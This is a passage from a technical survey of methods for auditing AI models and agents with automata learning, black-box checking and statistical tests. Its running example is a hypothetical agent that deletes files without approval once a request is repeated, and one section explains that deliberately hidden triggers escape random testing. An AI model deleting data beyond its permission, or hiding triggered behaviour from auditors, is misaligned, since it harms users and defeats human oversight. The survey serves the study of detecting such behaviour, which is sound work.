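In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) extracted if-then rules from two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. These models from the late 2010s fill in missing words and can't hold a conversation, so the study now matters mainly for its method. The team gave each model the sentence "[blank] was born [period] in [place] and is a [occupation]" and checked whether it rated "He" or "She" as more likely. A membership query was one combination of period, place, occupation and gender, and the answer was yes if the pronoun matched the gender. Because the target was the model's own choice of pronoun, its answers couldn't be wrong, as they could be for a rule about the outside world.

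The rules are Horn rules, which specify either that a set of conditions implies a single conclusion or that the conditions never occur together. In 1992 Angluin, Michael Frazier and Leonard Pitt published an efficient algorithm for learning such rules from membership and equivalence queries. Blum and colleagues name three obstacles to using this algorithm on a neural network.

1. The network can't answer equivalence queries. The team replaced each one with a batch of random combinations.
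2. The algorithm works with true-or-false variables, while the network reads sentences. The team wrote a lookup table that translates 26 variables into the words of the template.
3. The network's behaviour is unlikely to fit any set of Horn rules exactly.

The third obstacle required a new algorithm, because the 1992 one may never halt on such a target. Suppose an agent acts on a request if either a manager or an administrator has approved it. The auditor's first counterexample is a request with no approval, on which the agent doesn't act. The algorithm adds every Horn rule that would exclude this case: requests that lead to action always have a manager's approval, they always have an administrator's approval, and no request leads to action. A request that only a manager has approved then refutes the last two rules, and a request that only an administrator has approved refutes the first.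 The hypothesis is empty again, so the teacher can return the original counterexample, and the cycle can repeat forever. The correct rule has "a manager or an administrator" as its conclusion, and a Horn rule can't have an "or" in its conclusion.

The new algorithm fixes this by remembering the cases that received a yes. The two approved requests have only one feature in common, the request itself, and the unapproved request has only that feature, so no Horn rule can exclude the unapproved request without also excluding one of the approved ones. The algorithm records the unapproved request as an exception, with a special rule that excludes only this combination, and continues. It always halts, and if the answers to its equivalence queries are correct, it returns the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that the target satisfies.

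The number of queries needed depends on the number of exceptions. With *v* variables, *h* rules in the envelope and *k* possible exceptions, the proof allows at most (2*v* + 1)(*h* + *k*) equivalence queries and (*v* + 1)(*h* + *k*)² membership queries. For 26 variables, ten rules and no exceptions, the limits are 530 equivalence queries and 2,700 membership queries. A hundred exceptions raise them to 5,830 and 326,700, and the number of exceptions can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Blum and colleagues also prove that learning Horn envelopes efficiently is at least as hard as learning arbitrary logical formulas, so no simple improvement is likely to remove this dependence on exceptions.

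They ran the extraction ten times on each model with limits of 50, 100 and 200 simulated equivalence queries. At the highest limit, the rules that every model produced in all ten runs included "no female mathematicians", "no female footballers", "no female priests" and "no male nurses". The word "no" overstates what the models did, because the membership query recorded only which pronoun had the higher probability. In one example, about a nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934, the model gave "She" a probability of 79% and "He" 7%.

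The longer runs also found exceptions that an average would hide. At the highest limit, all ten runs on the larger BERT model produced the rule that a female lawyer must be in Australia, meaning the model wrote "She" for a lawyer only when the sentence mentioned Australia. At a limit of 100, no rule about lawyers appeared in seven or more of that model's ten runs. The shorter runs evidently stopped before the search was complete, so they don't support the PAC guarantee that random testing can give.

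The template allows six periods, ten places and eleven occupations, counting "unknown" as a value of each, so it can produce only 660 sentences. An auditor could have run them all and answered every equivalence query exactly. The extraction took 12 to 16 hours per run at the highest limit, so its benefit was a short, readable list of rules, not a reduction in queries. Three more attributes with ten values each would bring the total to 660,000 sentences, and choosing queries well would start to matter, but the rules would still describe only one sentence pattern. Blum and colleagues cite earlier evidence that changing only the tense of such a template changes the link between gender and occupation.

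### Which strings can a model write?

In *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) ask which strings a language model can produce. Here, the answer to a membership query is yes if the model could write the string and stop there. Language models give almost every token at least a tiny probability, so this definition needs a cutoff. Text generators commonly discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, and the goal is to learn which strings can still appear.

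Random testing works badly for this target because every string the model writes is a positive example. Suppose a model can write only strings of 1s. Every string it produces also fits the hypothesis that it can write any mixture of 0s and 1s, so no sample will contradict that hypothesis.

The team's algorithm, L*nsp, extracts more information from each sample. For every prefix of a string, it records next-symbol labels, which show whether the model could have stopped there and which symbols could have come next. For the model that writes only 1s, the first label rules out a 0 and so refutes the hypothesis that the model can generate any string. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that these labels are always enough in principle, because if two minimal automata differ, their labels differ on some string that the target can generate.

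If Angluin's secret string of *n* binary digits is the only string a model can write, the labels reveal it one digit at a time, so *n* + 1 queries are enough. For the 44-digit secret of the previous section, that is 45 queries instead of 17.6 trillion. But the labels don't help if the model can write any string that ends in a secret code, because every beginning can still be completed into a valid string.

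The labels also don't solve the problem of hidden triggers in a user's messages. They exist because the model itself writes the next symbol. To use them on the approval agent, an auditor would need to know whether any further user messages could lead to a deletion, which the model's next-token probabilities don't show.

L*nsp also uses generative queries, in which the learner supplies a beginning and the model completes the string. It works as follows.

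1. Sample a set of strings from the model, with their labels.
2. Build a hypothesis with membership queries, as in L*.
3. Compare the hypothesis's labels with the recorded ones, and stop if they all match.
4. Otherwise, turn the first mismatch into an ordinary counterexample. If the two disagree about stopping, the prefix itself is the counterexample. If the hypothesis allows a symbol that the model rules out, extend the prefix and that symbol to any string the hypothesis accepts. If the model allows a symbol that the hypothesis rules out, ask the model to complete the string.
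5. Use the counterexample to add a state, and return to step 2.

The result is a PAC guarantee over the strings that the model generates, where the automaton errs on a string if it gets any of the string's labels wrong. The guarantee requires the set of possible strings to be regular. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the strings.

Random testing needed a fresh sample for each hypothesis, but L*nsp uses the same sample throughout. This works because the number of small automata is limited, so a large enough sample makes it unlikely that any inaccurate one fits the sample by chance. With two symbols and at most ten states, there are at most about 10^24 automata. By the standard calculation, about 5,800 strings then guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

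This result depends on the generative and membership queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm for learning from labelled random strings alone would break standard cryptographic assumptions.

### What the extracted automata exposed

Bhattamishra and colleagues first trained small transformers on 11 regular languages, whose automata had between 2 and 86 states. Four of the languages consisted of brackets nested to a limited depth. The largest of these had four kinds of bracket nested up to three deep, and L*nsp recovered essentially all of its 86-state automaton from about 100 strings. L* without the next-symbol labels failed even with 1,000 strings, because about 99.5% of the samples were positive.

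The most useful results for auditing came from models that looked correct. In the language called Parity, a string is valid if it has an odd number of 1s, which an automaton can track with two states. All 1,000 strings sampled from one transformer trained on Parity were valid, but L*nsp extracted a 26-state automaton from it in ten seconds. The team then searched for strings on which this automaton and the intended one disagreed, and found 1,000 suspected errors in 16 seconds. Checking these against the transformer confirmed 987 of them. One was an invalid string of two 1s separated by nine 0s, which the transformer could generate as a complete string.

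Sampling had missed these errors because the transformer rarely made the wrong choice. The labels showed that it could have stopped at the wrong point, even in strings that it finished correctly. An auditor with access to next-token probabilities can therefore find some failures before they happen.

In the same experiment, all ten extraction runs on Parity returned the intended two-state automaton when they used 100 sampled strings. With 1,000 strings, seven of the ten runs found a disagreement between the model and that automaton, while three still found none. As with the approval agent, a match between the extracted automaton and the specification was weak evidence that the model followed the specification.

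Tomita-5, a standard test language, consists of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Its automaton has four states, but L*nsp extracted one with 28 states from an imperfectly trained transformer. The errors it exposed included a 26-digit string with thirteen 0s and thirteen 1s. Again, every string in a sample of 1,000 had been valid. Longer training removed the errors on Tomita-5, but the Parity model stayed unreliable.

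Bhattamishra and colleagues also extracted automata from two general-purpose language models from Meta, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They described a language in the prompt, gave a few examples, and restricted the model's output to two symbols and a line break. The extracted automata predicted every label correctly on 94% to 100% of new strings. The table's last column gives the same figure for the intended automaton, which shows how closely the larger model followed its instructions.

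| Rule in the prompt | Intended states | Extracted, 1 billion | Extracted, 7 billion | Intended automaton fits the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10" repeated any number of times | 3 | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| No three 0s in a row | 4 | 7 | 35 | 0% |
| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 61 | 128 | 76.6% |
| An odd number of 1s | 2 | 31 | 39 | 2.7% |
| Balanced brackets, at most four deep | 6 | 53 | 99 | 73.3% |

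A low figure in the last column means that the specification was a poor description of what the model could write. The figure can be low even if most of the strings the model wrote were valid, because a single wrong label anywhere in a string counts as a failure.

The team also compared the two models' automata to see how the models differed. On the third rule, the smaller model often allowed extra alternations, while the larger one excluded valid strings such as five 0s. On brackets, the smaller model sometimes stopped with one or two still open. An auditor could use such a comparison to check what changed between two versions of a system.

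The findings depend on the sampling settings. For the smaller model and the first rule, the extracted automaton contained two erroneous strings when the generator kept the most likely tokens up to a total probability of 90%, and more than 500 when the limit was 95%. If customers can change this setting, the system they use may have different possible outputs from the one the auditor examined.

L*nsp failed when the team added a second kind of bracket. With two kinds, fewer than 30% of the larger model's strings were valid, compared with over 90% with one kind. The algorithm passed 1,000 states without finding an automaton that fitted the sample, and an unfinished automaton with 384 states was right on about 64% of new strings. Poorly trained models generally led to automata with thousands of states. This is awkward for auditing because the systems that follow a rule least reliably are the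 hardest to describe.

### Learning from next-token scores

A language model's next-token probabilities differ at least slightly after almost any two conversations, so an automaton that captured them could need an enormous number of states. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) look for a simpler structure in the logits, the scores from which a model computes these probabilities.

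They arrange the scores in a matrix that resembles the observation table of L*. Each row is a history *h*. Each column combines a continuation *f* with a possible next token *z*. The entry is

log *P*(*z* | *hf*) − average over all tokens *y* of log *P*(*y* | *hf*)

where *P*(*z* | *hf*) is the probability that *z* comes next after *h* and *f*. Subtracting the average leaves only the differences between tokens. The model has logit rank *d* if, for any choice of histories and continuations, the matrix has rank at most *d*. In that case, there are *d* rows from which weighted sums produce all the others. L* has to keep every distinct row, but here a few hundred rows might account for an unlimited number of different ones.

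The learner needs an interface that accepts any text and returns the log-probability of every possible next token. Golowich and colleagues say that many commercial interfaces support such queries. They prove that a learner with this access can copy a model of approximately low logit rank in polynomial time. The copy can generate text by itself, and its distribution over whole texts is close to the original's.

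Samples alone wouldn't be enough, because even models of rank 2 can encode a puzzle called noisy parity. In this puzzle, one digit usually indicates whether a secret subset of the other digits contains an odd number of 1s. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can find the subset from random examples. A learner that can make queries can find it easily by changing one digit at a time and checking whether the prediction flips.

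The algorithm deals with wrong hypotheses much as L* does. It keeps a set of histories and continuations, uses them to predict the model's scores on freshly sampled text, and compares the predictions with the real scores. Whenever a prediction fails, the algorithm adds the continuation that exposed the failure as a new column. Each failure reveals a direction that the earlier columns didn't cover, and a matrix of rank *d* has only *d* independent directions, so the number of failures at each position in the text is roughly proportional to *d*.

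Real models fit the theorem's assumption only loosely. The theorem requires the error of the best rank-*d* approximation to shrink at least as fast as 1/*d*^*C* for some large constant *C*. Golowich and colleagues measured this error for OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 4,000 histories and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The error shrank roughly as 1/*d*^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by about 1,000.

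A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to a very small model that writes children's stories, learned a copy of rank 4,000. The copy could begin a recognisable story about an upset baby bear, though some of the wording was nonsensical (the bear "soundly looked down the newspaper").

A copy is less useful to an auditor than an automaton because it doesn't explain anything, and it may not preserve rare behaviour. Even if the copy's distribution is within 0.01 of the original's, a behaviour that occurs in one text in 10,000 could be missing from the copy. The copy would be convenient for experiments, but the auditor would have to confirm any finding on the original, as with the recurrent networks that imitate transformers.

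### Automata built without asking anything

The methods that come closest to real AI agents start from records of completed runs rather than queries. These records are easier to get than an agent that an auditor can reset thousands of times.

*Automata from Agent Traces* applies this approach to 12 public collections of runs, from agents that repair software, browse the web or serve customers. It reduces each step to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and creates one state for each activity plus a starting state, so each automaton tracks only the most recent activity. The automata have between 7 and 43 states and can replay nearly all the runs held back for testing. We can infer little about the agents from the automata's small size, because the method fixes the number of states in advance.

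That would hide the flaw in the approval example. Suppose the records distinguish approvals, requests, refusals and deletions. Deletions sometimes follow requests, so the automaton has a transition from "request" to "deletion". It can take that transition whether the request was approved, was the first, or was the third in a row. It could therefore replay every run that exposes the flaw without showing that anything was wrong.

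The method also drops any transition that occurs only once in the records, unless it is the only recorded transition out of its state. This simplifies the diagram, but it may remove what an auditor is looking for, such as a single unexplained deletion by the agent. Rare transitions also take many runs to observe. For a software-repair agent with 51 transitions, each present in at least 1% of runs, 693 independent runs are enough to see them all with 95% confidence. If the rarest appeared in one run in 10,000, the same formula would require about 69,000 runs.

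On a customer-service benchmark, one automaton built from the runs of four language models could replay all of the runs perfectly. The paper takes this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the language model does. It could also mean that the automaton is too coarse to show how the models differ. The frequencies within the automaton are more informative. On the best dataset, features based on them ranked a failed run above a successful one 94% of the time.

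*ATLAS* studies an agent that tries to gain full control of deliberately vulnerable computers. A language model first sorts the agent's commands and the computer's replies into categories, and a learning algorithm then builds a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition. The chain's states can reflect more than the last activity, because the algorithm separates states when the recorded behaviour after them differs. In the chain for one machine, the agent exploited a weakness immediately after finding it in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring.

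These chains contain information about the task. A much smaller language model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts when the researchers used the chains to suggest one step at a time, compared with 1 of 60 without help. But each chain came from only 20 runs. On the machine just mentioned, all 20 runs succeeded, which is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

Some methods learn only from runs already judged correct. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) uses three successful runs to identify the steps that every correct run must contain. In a small test on 25 further runs, the method detected all 14 failures. But it accepts extra steps between the required ones, so an agent that completed its task and also deleted an unrelated file could pass. This makes the method more useful to a developer checking whether an agent finished its task than to an auditor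 checking whether it did anything forbidden.

None of the three approaches lets an auditor ask about a case that isn't in the records, such as a third unapproved request in a row. *Automata from Agent Traces* acknowledges that recorded examples alone can't identify the automaton that produced them. An auditor with access to the agent could use an automaton inferred from the records as a first hypothesis and turn its missing transitions into membership queries.

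### From toy languages to open conversation

None of these studies uses L* or a related algorithm to audit a frontier model for unsafe behaviour. The closest is the extraction from Meta's two models, which are general-purpose and were given ordinary prompts. But the researchers allowed only two symbols and a line break, and the correct answer to every prompt was a string that a program could check.

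Removing the restriction on symbols would make the method impractical. Part of the work in L*nsp grows with the product of the numbers of states, test continuations and symbols. With 1,000 states and 1,000 continuations, this product is 2 million for two symbols and 50 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Bhattamishra and colleagues add that the strings a large language model can write may not form a regular language, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

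An auditor can avoid the large vocabulary by grouping messages into types, as in the approval example, but the number of states may still be a problem. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 128 states for a rule that takes five. If an agent with 20 message types also needed 128 states, the guaranteed upper bound for L# would be about 350,000 queries, not counting any search for counterexamples. The three states of the intended policy are therefore a poor guide to how many queries the auditor may need.

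Grouping messages into types also brings back the problem of wording, because an agent may treat two messages of the same type differently. The toy languages avoid this problem because a 0 is always the same symbol, so the bracket experiments can't show how often it would occur. An auditor would have to test each system, for instance by sending the same sequence of message types in several wordings and comparing the results.

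The method used to find errors on Parity seems more likely to carry over to auditing agents than the extraction of complete automata. It needed a precise rule to compare against, access to next-token probabilities and a way to check each suspected error on the model itself. An auditor could meet these conditions for a narrow part of an agent's output, such as the commands it can send to a file system, without describing the rest.

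## Must the auditor learn the whole behaviour?

An auditor who wants to know whether an agent deletes files without approval doesn't need a complete model of the agent. Seeing one unapproved deletion is enough. To learn the full automaton, the auditor would also have to find out whether the agent gives in at every third request or only once per conversation.

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) turn this into a stopping rule. The auditor tracks the version space, the set of hypotheses that fit the answers so far, and stops once the property holds for all of them or for none. Learning a system exactly settles every question about its behaviour, so checking one property never has to take more queries than learning the whole system, and it often takes far fewer.

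### Black-box checking

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced a method for this in *Black Box Checking* (1999). They had in mind a customer who must run acceptance tests on a product without seeing its design. The auditor writes the safety rule as a small automaton, then alternates between learning and checking.

1. Build a hypothesis with membership queries, as in L*.
2. Give the hypothesis and the rule to a model checker, a program that either finds a sequence on which the hypothesis breaks the rule or proves that there is none. This step takes no queries.
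3. If the model checker finds a sequence, send it to the system. If the system breaks the rule as predicted, report the violation and stop. Otherwise the sequence is a counterexample to the hypothesis, so return to step 1.
4. If the hypothesis obeys the rule, look for a counterexample with conformance tests such as the W-method. If one turns up, return to step 1. If none does, up to an agreed number of states, report that the system complies on that assumption.

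*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that compares every answer with the rule, so the search for a violation of that rule stops at the first one found, whichever step produced it.

In the approval example, the rule is "no deletion without approval". The agent uses up an approval at the next request, so the rule permits a deletion only after a sequence that ends in *ar*. The first hypothesis, that the agent never deletes anything, obeys the rule. Conformance tests then find *ar*, a permitted deletion, and after 11 queries L* proposes the intended policy, which also obeys the rule. The auditor allows for one extra state and runs the new W-method tests, shortest first. On the fourth test, *rrr*, the agent deletes a file without approval, so the audit ends after 15 queries. Completing the four-state model and testing it for one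 extra state would have taken 43 queries in total.

The model checker found no violations here because both hypotheses satisfied the rule. It helps when a hypothesis predicts a violation that the auditor has not yet tested. Suppose a third message type, *q*, forbids the agent to delete anything for the rest of the conversation. When L* builds its second hypothesis, it has found no difference between a fresh conversation and one that begins with *q*, since a single request produces no deletion in either. The hypothesis therefore treats them as the same state and predicts a deletion after *qar*. The model checker finds this sequence, and the auditor sends it to the agent. If the agent deletes the file, the auditor has found a violation, and if it refuses, L* learns that *q* leads to a new state.

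One confirmed run is enough to prove a violation only if the rule can be broken in a finite conversation. The rule "the agent eventually carries out every approved request" can't be, because the agent might still act later. Peled and colleagues handle such rules by repeating the loop suspected of breaking the rule. If the system is still in the loop after 1,000 repetitions, either it breaks the rule or it has more than 1,000 states.

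Compliance is harder to establish than a violation. When the system obeys the rule, step 4 has to run up to the agreed number of states, and a simple rule doesn't shorten this in the worst case. Peled and colleagues prove that even a two-state rule can require on the order of *p*^(*n* − 1) steps for a system with at most *n* states and *p* message types. With six states and 20 message types, that is 3.2 million steps. The hard cases are again systems that react only to a password. Peled and colleagues call them pathological and show that in almost all randomly generated machines, an error comes to light after a manageable number of steps. That result doesn't cover a system in which somebody has hidden a trigger on purpose, because such a system isn't randomly generated.

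### How much one rule saves in practice

Pellen and colleagues measured how many queries black-box checking saves on simulations of 77 real systems, mostly implementations of network protocols and industrial controllers. Where they could also learn the full model, black-box checking found a violation after 4,047 queries on average, compared with 251,733 for learning the model first and then checking it. In the least favourable case, black-box checking needed 53% as many queries.

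A crude model was usually enough to find a violation. The systems had 210 states on average, and the hypotheses had about 17 when the violations appeared. One controller had 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states exposed violations of five of its 17 rules. Auditors can therefore find violations in systems too large to learn. An average run found 278 of the 310 known violations, although full learning succeeded for only about half of the systems in which black-box checking found a violation.

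Tests generated from a rule alone, without a learned model, were much less effective. Pellen and colleagues compared them with black-box checking on 48 of the violations. Black-box checking found all 48, while the rule-only method found 32 with ten times as many tests. A rule such as "no deletion without approval" doesn't describe how to bring the system into the state where it fails, and the learned model supplies some of that information.

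The savings nearly vanished for systems that obeyed at least one of their rules. On those systems, black-box checking needed 120,833 queries on average, compared with 121,945 for full learning. Both figures leave out the last search for counterexamples, because the researchers had the true model and stopped once the hypothesis matched it. An auditor doesn't have the true model, so can't stop that way. When an earlier team learned a model of a real server for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, testing the final hypothesis took about half of the two days.

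All 77 systems were deterministic, and earlier researchers had already learned models of them, so the results may be better than an auditor would get with language-model agents. There is some evidence from neural networks. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) replaced the conformance tests with random ones and found misclassified inputs faster than they did by random sampling alone or by extracting an automaton first. Loops in the hypothesis often led them from one error to a whole family of errors. In the approval example, the four-state model has a loop of three requests, so it predicts an unapproved deletion at the sixth request, the ninth and so on. An auditor who has found one violation may therefore want to learn a little more, since a developer needs to know how far the fault extends.

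### Answers that come with an explanation

So far each answer has been a yes or no. Yadav and colleagues consider a provider who also explains each decision. Their auditor wants to know whether a feature, such as an applicant's postcode, is sensitive, meaning that changing it alone ever changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. By the random-testing formula, about 300 pairs are enough for a 95% chance of detecting a feature that changes the decision in at least 1% of pairs.

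For a linear classifier, a single query can be enough. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and approves the application if the total is at least zero. A feature is sensitive exactly when its weight isn't zero. The auditor submits an application *x* and asks for a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest input *x*′ that would get the opposite decision. The boundary between approval and rejection is flat, so the shortest path to it is perpendicular. The weights are also perpendicular to the boundary, so the difference between *x* and *x*′ is a multiple of the weights.

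Suppose the hidden weights are 2 for income in tens of thousands, 0 for age and −1 for a neighbourhood risk rating, and *b* is −10. An applicant aged 40 with an income of 40,000 and a risk rating of 3 scores 8 − 3 − 10 = −5 and is rejected. The closest approved application has an income of 60,000, the same age and a risk rating of 2. The differences are 2, 0 and −1, so the decision depends on the neighbourhood and not on age. The answer reveals the whole classifier, because *x*′ also shows where the boundary lies. A provider who wants to keep the model secret might refuse to give such explanations.

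The argument holds only if the classifier is linear and the explanation is honest and exact. Other explanations help less. An "anchor" describes a region around the input in which the decision stays the same, and in the worst case it gives no information beyond the decision itself. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path that led to each decision as the explanation. On one credit dataset, their auditor needed 54 queries on average to find that a tree with 1,030 nodes was sensitive to sex, while random testing needed 905.

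If a provider gives correct decisions but false explanations, the auditor can use one query to check whether *x*′ gets the opposite decision to *x*. Checking that no closer input does is much harder, because the auditor has to search the space between *x* and *x*′. Verifying anchors can take more queries than an audit without explanations.

Language models can give wrong explanations without anyone intending to deceive. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make predictions, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, and then to change the input so that their prediction would flip. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the team could test them all and find the smallest change that flipped the prediction. The models gave that change in 2.9% of cases, and in 14.9% when the prompt asked for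 the smallest change. When asked for the smallest change, they also gave many changes that were too small to flip the prediction.

Without it, the changes were usually far too large. To raise a prediction above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often chose the largest permitted values for floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors together. An auditor who applied the rule for linear classifiers would conclude that all four features matter. But an exaggerated counterfactual is still useful if it flips the prediction. The auditor can change the features back one at a time until the prediction returns to the original. The last change involved only one feature, so the prediction is sensitive to that feature. This takes at most one query per feature and works even if the explanation is dishonest or the classifier is nonlinear.

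### The nearest conversation with the opposite answer

Counterfactuals for sequences can make an otherwise impossible task easy. *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples* (Mousawi, San Pietro and Zilles, 2026) studies contrastive queries. A contrastive query on a sequence returns the usual yes or no, plus a closest sequence with the opposite answer, using a distance measure agreed in advance.

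Suppose an agent either shows a bad behaviour in every conversation of at least *n* messages, for some unknown *n*, or never shows it. Membership queries alone can't settle which, because *n* could always be larger than the longest conversation tried. A contrastive query about the empty conversation can settle it, because it returns the closest conversation that shows the behaviour or indicates that none exists. If distance depends first on the difference in length, the returned conversation has exactly *n* messages, so one query is enough. With any other distance, it has at least *n* messages, and the auditor can find *n* by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths.

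That last answer is why the query is so powerful. Whoever gives it must know that no conversation of any length shows the behaviour, which is exactly what an equivalence query for the hypothesis "never" would establish. Running the agent can't establish this.

Contrastive queries also help with rules about the order of events. Suppose an agent leaks data whenever a conversation contains any of several patterns, each a sequence of messages that must appear in order but can have anything in between. Mousawi and colleagues prove that membership queries can identify the patterns efficiently if there are exactly two, but not in general if there are exactly three. Contrastive queries with a suitable distance can efficiently identify any number of patterns, provided they all have the same length.

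### Estimating a gap between groups

Some properties are matters of degree. BAFA, the method in *Audit Me If You Can*, estimates how much better a language model ranks cases for one group than for another. If a model scores biographies by how likely the person is to be a nurse, the measure for each group is the chance that a randomly chosen nurse scores higher than a randomly chosen non-nurse. The fairness gap is the difference between the chance for men and the chance for women.

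BAFA does not try to reproduce the audited model in full. It trains two small language models, called surrogates, to match the scores collected so far to within a tolerance. One surrogate makes the gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible, and the two values of the gap form an interval. BAFA then queries the texts on which the surrogates disagree most, since those answers should narrow the interval fastest.

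The table gives the average number of queries needed to reduce the error to the stated level. The comparison method, stratified sampling, draws texts at random from each group.

| Audited system | Error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier with a planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier with a planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini scoring biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
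| GPT-4.1-mini scoring biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving came where the surrogate and the target were both versions of BERT and so closely resembled each other. On GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. The interval also contained the true gap less often than for the hate-speech classifier, where it did so more than 95% of the time.

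This matters because a real auditor doesn't know the true gap and has to decide when to stop from the interval. According to the paper, the interval is only a proxy and guarantees nothing when the surrogate and target differ in design. Yan and Zhang's earlier method for fairness audits offers stronger guarantees, but it needs a surrogate that closely mimics the audited model. BAFA also requires a large collection of texts with known correct answers and group labels, and the repeated training takes considerable computing power.

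### Choosing tests freely and stopping at will

Auditors often follow up whatever looks suspicious and stop when they have seen enough. These habits invalidate ordinary significance tests. An auditor who recalculates the result after every case and may continue indefinitely will eventually wrongly conclude that a good system is faulty. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a method that allows both habits. It tests the claim that the system meets a target on every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of inputs.

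The auditor bets against this claim, starting with one imaginary unit of money. Suppose the target is 90% correct and the auditor suspects that the system gets 60% right on some group. After each randomly drawn case from that group, the auditor multiplies the money by the probability of the result if accuracy is 60%, divided by its probability if accuracy is 90%. A correct answer multiplies the money by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and an error multiplies it by 0.4/0.1, or four.

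If the system is right exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × ⅔ + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the system does better, the auditor loses on average. This holds for every group that meets the target, so the auditor can switch between such groups after any result and the bets will still be fair or losing. The chance that such bets ever turn one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who stops and reports a failure on reaching 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of failing a system that meets the target.

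Four errors in ten cases give 4⁴ × (⅔)⁶, or about 22.5, which is enough to end the audit. Three errors in ten give only about 3.7, and the auditor can continue. Errors in the first three cases would give 64 and end the audit immediately.

The guarantee covers only groups of the stated size. In the earlier example, one ordinary conversation in 10,000 exposed the approval agent's flaw. If a group made up 5% of all conversations and included every one that exposed the flaw, its results would still be 99.8% correct, so the agent would meet the target. For the customer whose software repeats refused requests, one conversation in ten exposes the flaw, and a group made up of those conversations would have no correct results. If the rule is that the agent must never delete a file without approval, one confirmed unapproved deletion is enough to show that the agent broke it, without any bets.

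A pass takes longer to establish here too. Zhou and colleagues let the auditor bet in the other direction, against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a budget of *m* cases. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before case *m*, because the strategy might still succeed. A pass therefore applies to one strategy and one budget. It is evidence about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any failing group.

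The experiments show that a pass can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues simulated systems that did badly on chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where the fault was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases, but auditors who spread their tests evenly over the known groups often passed the faulty systems. An auditor that learned from earlier answers did much better in a test on software that extracts social information from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category, and the auditor gradually focused on the weak categories without knowing in advance which they were.

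## What if the answers are random, ambiguous or misjudged?

L* and black-box checking treat every recorded yes or no as a fact about the system. With an AI agent, that record can be unreliable. Given the same messages, the agent may delete a file in one run and leave it alone in the next. The person or program judging the transcript may misread it. Or the agent may do something that the definition of the behaviour doesn't settle, such as moving the file to the recycle bin. Repeating the query helps when the agent's replies vary, but if the judge makes the same mistake every time, repetition makes the wrong answer look more certain.

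### How many repetitions does a varying reply need?

When replies vary, "does the agent delete a file after *rrr*?" may have no yes-or-no answer. The auditor can instead ask whether the agent deletes the file more than half the time, run the conversation *k* times, each time from a fresh state, and record the majority answer. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) attributes this remedy to Sakakibara (1991), who proposed it for errors that occur independently each time.

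Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk. If the true rate is at least *g* away from one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2*kg*²). To keep the total risk over *Q* queries below δ, the auditor allows each query a risk of δ/*Q*, which takes

*k* = ln(*Q*/δ)/(2*g*²)

repetitions, rounded up. L* needed 27 membership queries for the approval agent. With a total risk of 5% and rates of at most 20% or at least 80%, so that *g* is 0.3, each query takes 35 repetitions, or 945 calls to the agent in all. If the rates may be as close to one half as 45% or 55%, each query takes about 1,260 repetitions, and the total is about 34,000 calls.

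Adding up the risks is valid even though L* chooses its queries as it goes. Until the first wrong majority, L* makes the same queries it would have made with perfect answers, so the first mistake must fall on one of those 27 queries. The formula also gives more repetitions than necessary. An exact calculation shows that 19 are enough when *g* is 0.3.

The number of queries affects *k* much less than the gap does. For the 2,377 queries of the ten-state example, *k* rises only from 35 to 60. But the auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, and no fixed number of repetitions can settle a rate of exactly one half. If a query's votes are still close when the budget runs out, the auditor should record it as unclear.

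One half is often the wrong threshold for a safety rule. If the agent gives in to the third request 20% of the time, the majority answer to *rrr* is a reliable no, and L* recovers the intended policy. An auditor who wants to catch any deletion that happens in at least 1% of runs can record a yes after one confirmed deletion. To record a no, the auditor then needs about 630 runs without a deletion, for the same total risk of 5% over 27 queries, which comes to at most about 17,000 calls.

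Randomness can also leave the agent in different states after the same messages. If it sometimes deletes a file at the second request, the vote on the third request of *rrr* combines runs in which it deleted the file with runs in which it didn't. The auditor should therefore record what the agent does after every message and compare only runs in which it has behaved the same way so far.

### How one wrong answer creates a state

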